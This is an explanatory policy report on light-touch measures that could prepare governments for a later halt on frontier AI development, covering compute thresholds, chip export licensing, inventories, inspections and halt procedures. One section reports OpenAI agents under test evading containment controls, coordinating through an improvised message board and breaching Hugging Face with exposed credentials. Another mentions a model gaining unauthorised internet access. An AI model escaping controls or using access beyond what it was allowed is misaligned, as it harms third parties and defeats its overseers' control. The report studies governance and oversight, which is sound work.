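# Light-touch government measures that prepare for a later halt on AI development

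## What is a halt on AI development, and what would it mean to prepare for one?

A halt on AI development is a binding government order, national or international, that stops companies from developing or deploying the most capable AI systems for months or longer. An off switch is the means to carry out such an order on demand. It consists of the technology to find and shut down the relevant computers, the laws that authorise the order, and the institutions that enforce it. A halt would bind frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

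An off switch could take years to build, and many of the people who would have to build it do not want a halt, or do not want one yet. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett and Scher (2025) ask which light-touch measures would put the world in a better position to move to an off switch later. Light-touch measures are government actions that leave companies in charge of AI development and place little burden on them. Their examples are export controls, which require a licence to send goods such as AI chips abroad, and requirements for visibility and transparency reporting, but they do not pursue the question further.

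### Training, weights and chips

Developers produce a modern AI model by training it, starting from a very large set of numbers with arbitrary values. A training program repeatedly feeds the model text and other data, measures how far its guesses are from the right answer, and adjusts the numbers so that the next guess is slightly better. Pretraining, the stage that gives the model its basic abilities, takes the most time and money, as UA.News explains in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Further rounds of training then shape the model's behaviour and improve particular skills.

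Training produces the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's agreement, so a halt cannot simply undo an earlier theft or open release. Companies charge for running models on users' requests, which is called inference. A halt could therefore stop training and leave much of their business alone. In November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, with exceptions for narrow models such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, while companies continue to sell inference, as Constantin reports in *DealBook AGI panel* (2026). Barnett and Scher consider a wider halt, which might cover pretraining, later training and deployment. Their halt would have to become global, because a halt in the United States alone would be safe only for as long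 as the American lead lasted.

Training and running AI systems both require compute, the processing power of specialised AI chips, which frontier developers use by the thousand in large data centres. Governments can regulate training by counting the floating-point operations (FLOP) a training run uses and applying rules to runs above a set number, called a compute threshold. Barnett and Scher, drawing on a 2024 paper by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, give four reasons why compute is a good target for regulation. Large collections of chips are hard to hide, advanced training needs many of them, officials can count them, and the supply chain depends on few firms. Barnett and Scher also acknowledge weaknesses. Better algorithms may reduce the number of chips that a dangerous system needs, owners may scatter chips or leave them unrecorded, and countries outside the present supply chain may learn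 to make their own. Governments can regulate AI through compute now, but these changes may prevent them from doing so in ten years.

### The MIRI agenda and its four scenarios

MIRI is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, founded in 2000, that has shifted its focus from technical research towards policy and public communication since 2023. The agenda, dated May 2025, gives the views of MIRI's Technical Governance Team and lists about 400 research questions. The question about light-touch preparations is a minor one, without the star that the team gave to the roughly 40% of projects it considers especially important.

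Barnett and Scher expect AI systems that far surpass human experts, possibly in this decade. They regard human extinction as the default result if such systems arrive soon, because nobody knows how to give them reliable goals. They want a global halt, for decades if necessary, but they see too little political will for one, so they mainly ask that humanity preserve the option. They then describe four ways governments might respond to advanced AI.

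- **Off switch and halt.** Countries together build the means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work, and at some point use them. A halt might open with an emergency response, continue as a pause of months to years and settle into a long moratorium.
- **US National Project.** The US government takes a leading role in development, races to build superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at everything of strategic importance) before China, and uses it to control AI development elsewhere.
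- **Light-touch.** Company chiefs and boards stay in charge and the government intervenes little, much as now.
- **Threat of sabotage.** The great powers hold each other's AI back by threatening rival projects with anything from cyberattacks to the destruction of data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues had described a similar arrangement in 2025 under the name "mutual assured AI malfunction".

Barnett and Scher rate each scenario on four dangers: loss of control to AI systems, misuse by people such as terrorists, war between great powers, and lock-in, meaning a lasting bad order such as a stable global dictatorship.

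| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements. The comparison favours the top row more than it appears to, because that row's ratings seem to describe a halt that works, while the difficulty of achieving one is listed separately as a drawback. Barnett and Scher name the political and technical feasibility of a halt as their most important assumptions.

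Barnett and Scher argue that light-touch government is dangerous and cannot last. They see danger in companies racing one another, in foreign states stealing weights that the companies cannot protect, and in the open release of models that could help a terrorist build a biological weapon. Some people hope to meet that last threat with "defensive acceleration", which means developing protective technology faster than attackers can develop weapons. Barnett and Scher doubt that this can work in every field, since pathogens look much easier to make than to stop. They also consider how the present course might end well: one country gains a commanding lead, defences hold, or the United States and China agree to inspect each other's work. They argue that all of these outcomes still require the problem of giving AI reliable goals to turn out to be fairly easy.

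The claim that the light-touch world cannot last requires only that AI systems start to matter for weapons and the balance of power, and that governments notice. Officials seem unlikely to leave such systems to company boards for long. Some writers value the light-touch world because several competing companies would spread power more widely than one national project. That is a reason to want it to last, but it doesn't show that it will, and Barnett and Scher think the net effect on power is unclear.

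Pressure to take AI seriously as a security matter could lead governments to build an off switch, but it could just as well lead them to race other countries. The same measures may serve both. Barnett and Scher list export controls as one way to prepare for an off switch, and also include these controls in their US National Project scenario, where the purpose is to stay ahead of China. They say that much of the work for one scenario would help the other. A chip rule that makes a halt easier to enforce may also help the country that wrote it to race, so whether it counts as preparation for a halt depends partly on what else that government does.

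### Why the question became practical in 2026

MIRI's *Summary* of the agenda still described light-touch government as the state of affairs in April 2026. Three months later, several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and set up controls meant to keep them off the internet. The models were working as agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and they got round the controls. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that they turned an internal software-package system into a message board, found exposed Hugging Face credentials, and between 11 and 13 July ran code on 41 of the platform's data-processing machines and downloaded four private code repositories. About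 1,200 agents communicated on the board and about 700 later took part in the attack, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, citing a review by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

The damage was limited. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July, Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with its public models, but it did not know whose model had attacked it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July. For most of a week, neither company knew that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack.

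OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", which is also Barnett and Scher's term for an AI emergency that alerts the world to the danger and might set off a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. That month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them had gained unauthorised internet access, as Business Standard reports in *Is AI development outpacing human control?* On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and he called for the US government to have the power to halt development temporarily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. None of this amounts to a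 halt, because the companies chose their own delays and can end them when they like. Most of the discussion was about "pacing", the word used in an open letter from more than 1,000 frontier AI employees. The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, takes the word to mean moderating when AI above a given level of capability arrives. By the end of November, Congress was negotiating over closer tracking of AI chips sold abroad and tighter export controls, with support from both Anthropic and OpenAI. These measures are similar to the examples Barnett and Scher had listed eighteen months earlier.

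### Who wants a halt, who wants the option, and who wants neither

Barnett and Scher believe that a halt is necessary, as do the signatories of an appeal that the Business and Human Rights Centre lists as *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Hendrycks proposed a pause on the largest training runs for a different reason. He told his audience that he used to favour narrow technical rules, but that the companies had blocked them for years and only a blunter intervention was left.

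Amodei considers a stop or pause in AI development hard to achieve and undesirable, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on his November essay. Yet he wants authorities to be able, under a clear procedure, to block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses unacceptable risks. For now, this puts him close to people with a far darker view of the technology, who also want the capacity to intervene to be in place before it is used. They disagree about when to use it and for how long. The power Amodei wants would apply to one dangerous model at a time, whereas Barnett and Scher want to be able to stop the whole field for decades, which would require much more infrastructure.

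In September, President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, raised a different objection on a panel with Hendrycks, saying that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". His objection deserves more attention than Trump's because it counts against the preparations as well as the halt. To know where the chips are and what their owners do with them, a government must already carry out some surveillance.

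How bad that is depends on how many chips a dangerous training run needs. As long as it needs many thousands, inspectors can watch a modest number of very large buildings and leave everyone else alone. If better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed far enough, Hodak's picture starts to look accurate. Barnett and Scher concede that governments could abuse an off switch for authoritarian ends. As a remedy, they propose a treaty with equal duties for all parties and shared enforcement. That may be right, but nobody has yet tried it on AI.

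Much of this disagreement depends on a few beliefs that Barnett and Scher state as their assumptions. Someone who thinks researchers can learn to control advanced AI as they go will probably want the option to halt but hope never to use it. Someone who trusts defensive technology to keep up may not want even the option. Someone who thinks a halt can't be enforced has little reason to prepare for one, however frightening they find the technology.

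### Which measures count as light-touch

Barnett and Scher define light-touch as a regime in which governments let private development proceed with minimal intervention. That definition describes a country's whole approach, so it is of little help in classifying individual measures. Three questions are more useful: whether the measure costs the firm little compared with its continuing business, whether the government can withdraw it and leave the firm roughly where it was before, and whether the firm still decides what to train and what to release.

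For example, the policy framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 would require developers to report serious security incidents to a government agency within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. This duty meets all three criteria, because it takes staff time and may cause some embarrassment but little else, a legislature can repeal it, and the developer keeps every decision about its models.

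The same framework also contains a measure that is not light-touch. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic argues that the government should be able to block the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. This power costs almost nothing while it is unused, and a legislature could repeal it as easily as the reporting duty. But once an official uses it, the developer may lose the income from a model that took months and a great deal of money to train, and no longer decides whether to release it. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, fails to be light-touch for the same reason, because it would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". Any off switch must include the authority to order a stop, and no light-touch measure can supply that authority.

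Export controls are harder to classify as light-touch or not, because the burden depends on the firm. One proposal before Congress in November would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. American frontier developers would bear little burden, since they could go on training as before while foreign competitors got fewer chips, but Nvidia would lose the Chinese market for those chips.

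## What would a government need on the day it ordered a halt?

Suppose an AI system escapes its developer's control and does far more damage than OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, and the US president orders frontier developers to stop. No government has issued such an order, but published proposals are detailed enough to work out how one might unfold. The steps show what officials would need to have ready.

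The simplest order, from the AI Futures Project, would temporarily forbid companies to improve the capabilities of their best models, including models they use only internally. One way to enforce this is to make companies use all their compute on inference for outside customers, who would notice little at first.

### The first day

Someone must first tell the government that it has a reason to act. In July, a government that relied on public news would have learned of the Hugging Face attack several days before it learned which company to stop. A halt therefore needs a trigger (an event or measurement that refers the decision to a named official) and someone with a duty to report it.

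The trigger for a halt might be a capability. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives the example of autonomous replication, an AI system's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a threshold on training compute, because tests of a model can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. Officials can also apply a compute threshold before training ends. Better algorithms will make any fixed threshold obsolete, so the paper calls for an expert panel to revise it regularly. A compute threshold would also have been little help in July, when the danger came from models under test rather than a new training run. A government would probably want both kinds of trigger, as well as incident reports.

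Government lawyers would need to name a law that allows the order, since a company could otherwise ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would also need to know whom to notify. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, and over 200 by 2030. Officials could phone the developers of ten models in an afternoon, but they would need an up-to-date register to reach the developers of 200. Developers also rent compute from other firms, so the register should include cloud companies and data-centre operators, which can cut off a customer that ignores the order.

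Engineers at the companies need to know exactly what to stop. Pretraining is easy to pause. Training programs regularly save the weights, so engineers can stop a run the same day and resume it months later with little loss. The order must also cover later rounds of training, small experiments with new methods, and the AI agents that write and run research code for the company. Otherwise developers could keep improving their existing models. The all-inference rule covers all of these activities, because none of them serves an outside customer. The rule needs a strict definition of a customer, or a developer could route its own research through a friendly firm.

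If the emergency involves a model that is already running, stopping training won't help, and officials must restrict inference too. Barnett and colleagues consider this "relatively technically straightforward" as long as the system stays inside data centres, where operators can switch it off. If it has spread to personal computers, they aren't sure anyone could shut it down. Their ideas for further research include last resorts such as cutting off parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic-pulse weapons to disable electronics over a wide area.

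### The first weeks

During the first week, officials must decide which data centres the order covers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes the strictest published limits. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is low by present standards. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft would also ban keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

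The speed of these chips helps explain why the number is so small. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. Sixteen of them at full speed would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. An unmonitored owner could do a good deal of small-scale work but would take a long time to cross the upper limit. A short American order could set its limit far higher and require monitoring of only the largest sites.

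Officials need an inventory of chips. Without one, they would have to rely on developers' lists, which would leave out anything a developer wanted to hide. Officials could also overlook a company that nobody had thought of as a frontier developer. Finding the chips would be much easier if sales records already existed.

The government would next need to check quickly that companies had complied. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible ceiling for a training run and 10²⁰ operations a second as a possible limit on the capacity of a computing cluster. A cluster at that limit, about 100,000 H100s, could reach the ceiling in 28 hours at full speed. An inspector who visited once a month would miss the whole run. Scher and colleagues would therefore give inspectors continuous physical access to chips until engineers have developed tamper-resistant checks on the chips.

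Inspectors must be able to tell training from inference, preferably without reading customers' requests. Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly, while chips that answer requests can work in much smaller groups, so the traffic between chips helps show which they are doing. The AI Futures Project suggests network taps, which record this traffic, as one way to audit how a company uses its compute. For an order within the United States, it thinks outside auditors with extensive access to a company's systems would be enough.

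A sensible order would also require developers to list every copy of their model weights, including those saved from interrupted training runs, and to restrict access to them. It would ban publishing the weights or sending them abroad. It would not require developers to destroy the weights, because that would end the services the order allows and make the halt harder to reverse. These measures work only if security was good before the halt, since officials cannot recall stolen copies.

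Finally, Washington does not control how long the order can last. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The AI Futures Project puts the Chinese lag at four to eight months, but estimates that catching up would take about a year if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn from American models and algorithms. Scher and colleagues think even an agreement between the two countries might hold for only a couple of years before developers elsewhere reached the frontier. A longer halt requires other countries to halt too, and their governments will want to check American data centres themselves.

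### How ready are the tools?

Barnett and colleagues' *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists 35 technical and administrative interventions that could help to halt dangerous AI work. It grades the technological readiness of 15 as high, 12 as medium and 8 as low, as the table shows. High means that no technological hurdle remains, and medium means that the tool would take significant effort to put into practice. Low means that there is no working prototype or that important details are still undefined.

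| Area | High readiness | Medium readiness | Low readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Tracking shipments; periodic inspection of data centres; continuous monitoring of data centres | Concentrating chips in declared data centres | Location tracking built into chips |
| Chip manufacturing | Watching for new factories; shutting factories down verifiably | Controlling equipment and materials; inspecting factories | Checking that new chips contain the required control mechanisms |
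| Use of compute | Compute thresholds; monitoring or restricting whole data centres | Capability thresholds; deciding which data centres to monitor; inference-only chips | Controls built into chips; controls in software; controls on consumer computers |
| Oversight of developers | Reports on capabilities; outside evaluations; espionage; whistleblowers | Inspections of safety and security; in-house auditors | Automated auditors |
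| Spread of models | Controlled access for selected users; limits on open release | Security for weights; security for algorithms | Models that run only on certain hardware; models that resist further training |
| Research | Tracking researchers; rules that forbid models to help with research on algorithms | Defining and banning dangerous research; surveillance of research | None |

These grades are Barnett and colleagues' own estimates from July 2025. They define the levels but report no tests or expert survey to support the individual grades, and MIRI's own web page for the workshop paper *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes its ideas as "relatively nascent". The grades also cover only the technology, so following the movements of leading AI researchers gets a high grade even though a democratic government would have great difficulty justifying it.

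Barnett and colleagues also judge whether each of five plans requires a given intervention, may require it, or would only benefit from it. For the three plans written by other people, they relied on what each plan mentions and what they thought it implicitly needed. Those plans are a 20-year ban on superintelligence with licences for large training runs, compute limits enforced by the chips themselves, and Hendrycks and colleagues' strategy of deterrence by sabotage.

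The other two plans are Barnett and colleagues' own. "Last-minute Wake-up" is the closest to the hypothetical order. Governments act only after AI has caused substantial harm, deal with the emergency, and then monitor compute worldwide. The "Chip Production Moratorium" would stop factories from making new AI chips. Rival states could verify the moratorium with satellite images and electricity readings, and it might not require control over existing chips.

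All five plans need substantial control over compute, through chip tracking, data centre monitoring or limits on manufacturing. Most also need secure model weights and limits on open release, and most depend on some tools that are far from ready. Barnett and colleagues conclude that international chip tracking should start soon and that, without significant work now, a later halt will be difficult even if governments want one.

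Al Ramiah and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with their "Compute Pause Button", a proposed global system for stopping training runs above a compute threshold. It combines changes to hardware, such as chips that refuse to exceed a set amount of computation, with records of who holds chips and legal limits on their sale and production. They compare the system to taxation, in which a tax code sets the rate, employers withhold the tax from wages, and auditors later look for evasion. A halt likewise needs a rule, a means of enforcing it and a separate check that the enforcement worked, so a chip register alone would not stop anyone. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of their mechanisms, particularly the hardware changes, are not ready to use.

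### Could the United States act without preparing?

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project claimed that the US government could already make American AI companies slow down with "essentially no further preparation and little setup time", though preparation would make the slowdown more effective and less costly. The group spent less than a week on its proposals and calls them tentative. It describes four options, the first of which is a temporary pause during which all compute would go to external inference.

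A less severe option is to require companies to split their compute between uses. For example, at least 70% could go to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research that the company must publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so it treats these requirements as roughly equivalent to a 90% minimum for outside customers.

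The duty to publish helps because auditors often can't tell whether an experiment serves safety or capabilities, but they can check whether the company has published it. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would have to fund the work itself and then give the results to its competitors. But companies may keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which could make the research less relevant. The group would therefore start with a safety share of about 5%, allow some exceptions for sensitive code, and raise the share once the system worked.

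As an alternative to compute shares, the government could bar companies from using a model in their own AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. This would slow progress most when AI contributes most to research. It would also delay a new model's first opportunity to sabotage the training of its successor. Auditors would have to decide which uses of AI count as research. One reader of the AI Futures Project's post also pointed out that it is hard to say when a model has finished training, because companies keep adjusting their models.

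The most ambitious option is for the government to limit the risk each company may take. Several outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to catastrophe, and the company would have to stay below a maximum. The AI Futures Project uses about 1% a month per company as an example. Three companies at that limit for eighteen months would together run a risk of about 40% that AI systems take over irreversibly. The group admits that this is enormously high, but its illustrative figure for development at full speed is 75%. It considers a limit on risk the best option if done well, but also the one that a hostile or incompetent government could most easily misuse, because it depends on the assessors' judgement.

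The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could act with little preparation, while Barnett and colleagues warn that a later halt will be difficult without significant work now. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from the scale of the halt each is considering. The AI Futures Project has in mind a halt of about a year at a handful of American companies, whereas Barnett and colleagues want to stop AI development worldwide, perhaps for decades. The AI Futures Project also thinks preparation matters much more for an international pause. Without it, countries might have to switch off most of their AI chips, because no government could otherwise be confident that the others were only running inference.

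The MIRI grades partly support the AI Futures Project on a short American halt order. Compute thresholds, inspections, data centre monitoring and protected channels for whistleblowers all get high grades for readiness. The main exception is the in-house auditors the AI Futures Project relies on, whose readiness Barnett and colleagues grade as medium. The AI Futures Project recommends vetting auditors and negotiating their access in advance.

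The claim is weaker on law and access. Readers of the post objected that no current statute mentions limits on how companies divide their compute, and that a new regulation usually takes 12 to 24 months. One cited a Supreme Court ruling against tariffs that the president had imposed under an emergency-powers law, and argued that courts would be just as sceptical if he used such laws to slow AI. Another replied that Congress can pass emergency laws within days. The AI Futures Project concedes that some of its options may need approval from Congress. A further objection was that METR's access at Anthropic, the group's example of deep access for auditors, is voluntary. A company could welcome auditors while their findings did it no harm, then send them away when those findings threatened to stop a training run.

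The AI Futures Project is probably right that the United States could impose a crude, short pause if the companies obeyed. A government that knows little can still order companies to stop everything. It needs inventories, definitions and inspectors to stop only the dangerous work while hospitals and businesses keep the AI services they use, and it needs them even more if a company resists. A halt may still be possible without preparation, but it would be more disruptive, and leaders may hesitate to order it during a crisis.

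### Which light measures could supply these needs?

Several groups propose preparations that leave development in private hands. *Radical Optionality* recommends reporting duties, government powers to gather information, secure disclosure channels and whistleblower protection. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, a think tank, made 23 recommendations, choosing measures that should be worth having even if the risk turns out to be small. It is wary of slowing AI down because more advanced AI could speed up economic growth and the search for new cures. It would move resources away from automated AI research only when that research crossed a threshold of serious risk.

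IFP's proposals centre on two federal bodies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which works on testing and standards, would receive at least $84 million a year and help industry build verification technology, including a data centre whose use outsiders could fully verify. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, would track sales of American chips. IFP also wants the United States to use its talks with China to prepare ways of checking compliance.

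These measures could partly meet most of the needs of a halt. The main exception is legal authority, for which the closest light-touch measure is to have a bill ready. The table lists a measure for each need and what that measure would leave undone.

| What a halt needs | Light measure that could help | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of chips | Sales records that chipmakers and distributors give to BIS | Chips that owners resell, move or smuggle |
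| List of developers and models | A duty to report large training runs and models in internal use | Developers that hide their work or stay below the threshold |
| Trigger | Incident reports, capability reports and protection for whistleblowers | Agreement on which event should lead to a halt |
| Legal authority | A draft bill that Congress could pass quickly | The power to order a halt |
| Inspectors | More staff for CAISI and trials with auditors inside companies | A right of entry that companies cannot withdraw |
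| A way to tell training from inference | Public funding for prototypes and a test data centre | Devices that rival governments trust |
| Secure weights | Common security guidelines, tested in a government facility | A duty to follow them, and control over copies already stolen or released |
| Foreign reciprocity | Talks with China about risk and verification | A binding agreement |

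## Do export controls on chips make a later halt easier or harder?

Export licensing is the main way companies already tell the US government who is buying advanced AI chips, so it could supply part of the inventory that a halt would need. The purpose of the controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, is to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture chips critical for military advantage. Whether they also help prepare for a halt depends partly on how well they work and partly on how China responds.

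### How chip licensing works

BIS requires a licence to export AI chips, or servers containing them, to certain countries or customers if the chips exceed set performance thresholds. BIS measures performance partly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000.

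TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI chips at its factories in Taiwan. US law still covers them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends licensing to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. The version of this rule for advanced AI chips applies worldwide (Tom's Hardware, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*).

An export license application identifies the chips, the quantity, the buyer and the intended use. BIS reviews it under a stated policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless they find a good reason to approve, while case-by-case review leaves the outcome open. In fiscal year 2023, BIS took 38 days on average to decide and refused 2% of 37,943 applications for goods of all kinds, according to Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025). By August 2025,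 BIS had lost staff and experts, and one US official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. An agency in that condition would struggle to inventory chips during an emergency.

After delivery, BIS relies heavily on the seller. A seller breaks the law if it ships chips knowing that they will go to a forbidden use, and it is still liable if it avoids finding out. Under rules that took effect in November 2026, a seller is presumed to have this knowledge if a customer refuses to provide information about its own clients, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Officials can also inspect a buyer's premises, but they cannot visit every data centre.

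Licensing alone doesn't let officials confirm who uses a chip after its sale, notice when someone diverts it through a third country, or stop restricted customers from renting equivalent computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that controls work only if officials can do all three.

### What a halt could gain

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield, who called export controls the start of a "de facto non-proliferation regime" for the most advanced AI chips. If fewer countries hold large numbers of chips, fewer governments have to agree to a halt and inspectors have fewer places to visit. Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that at the end of 2025 China had AI computing power equal to roughly 2 million Nvidia H100 chips, or about 9% of the world's total, even with smuggled chips included. China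 would probably have bought far more without the controls. In one quarter of 2025 its companies bought $4.6 billion worth of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls, according to The Daily Star's *US licenses Nvidia to export chips to China*.

But the controls also spread chips to more countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), once Chinese companies could no longer buy the best chips, many rented them abroad, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips. A halt would now need cooperation from these countries' governments too.

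Licensing also creates records of chip sales, but mostly of sales to foreign buyers. A company needs no export licence to sell chips inside the United States, where American frontier developers do much of their training. The records therefore contain very little about the companies that a US order to halt AI development would reach first.

Controls on manufacturing may help a later halt more than controls on finished chips. The most advanced factories need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print tiny circuits onto silicon and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked to feed data to the processor quickly. A country that lacks either will struggle to make AI chips in large numbers. That lengthens breakout time, which is how long a party breaking a halt would need to reach a forbidden capability. Scher and colleagues, who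 drafted MIRI's treaty, therefore want governments to track chips and keep the supply chain in a few countries before any agreement exists.

### From the 2022 rules to the H200 licences

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting sales to China of the fastest AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with slower chips that stayed within the limits. One was the H800, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 and R1 models, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). BIS tightened the rules in October 2023 and added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes the December rules as an attempt to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its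 domestic chip industry.

The AI Diffusion Rule might have helped a later halt more than any other export rule, but it never took effect. The outgoing Biden administration published it in January 2025. It would have created a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers, and required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies and American allies protested, and the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025 without replacing it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the legal authority behind the rule survived, and that officials later used that authority to require a licence for foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

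US policy on chip sales to China changed several times in 2025. The Trump administration banned the H20 in April, reversed the ban in July and began issuing licences in August, but China then restricted H20 imports. In December Trump allowed sales of the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers. Each chip had to pass through the United States for inspection, and the US government would collect 25%, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. In January 2026 a new rule replaced the presumption of denial for these chips with case-by-case review.

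Licensing records are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published those for AI chip sales to China. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and that BIS approved 879,868. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

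None of the approved chips had shipped by 11 May. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China.

An H200 has about the same TPP as an H100, so full delivery would have given Chinese companies more computing power than Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025. The US government would have had a record of every buyer, but inspectors could have examined the chips only with the Chinese government's permission. The controls also gave little protection against a change of policy, because BIS needed no new law to approve the sales.

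### Megaspeed and the chips for rent

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company founded in 2023, shows how records of chips can develop gaps after a sale. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites accounted for only about 86,000, according to reporting cited by Epoch AI. The other 50,000 chips, most of them newer than the H100, are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s and could together perform 10²⁵ operations in about a day at full speed. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that it diverted no chips.

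US officials opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026), a digest of other reports, reports that US and Singaporean officials inspected a site that same month. But BIS did not add Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List until 23 November 2026. Sales to companies on the list require a licence, and applications to sell to these seven face a presumption of denial. Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026) reports that investigations continue in the US and Singapore.

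Some delay was reasonable because criminal cases need careful evidence, but officials enforcing a halt could not wait eighteen months to learn what had happened to 50,000 chips. Nvidia had the sales records and acted within weeks, which suggests that officials should obtain such records routinely rather than only after suspicion arises.

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips that stayed outside China. An October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries when the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but left unclear whether it covered renting computing power. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

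Under the interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are for a data centre that gives companies with headquarters in China, or in certain other restricted countries, more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 750 H100s). Linked data centres count as one. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also applies if an operator begins such a service with chips it already has. Operators that were already serving these customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use.

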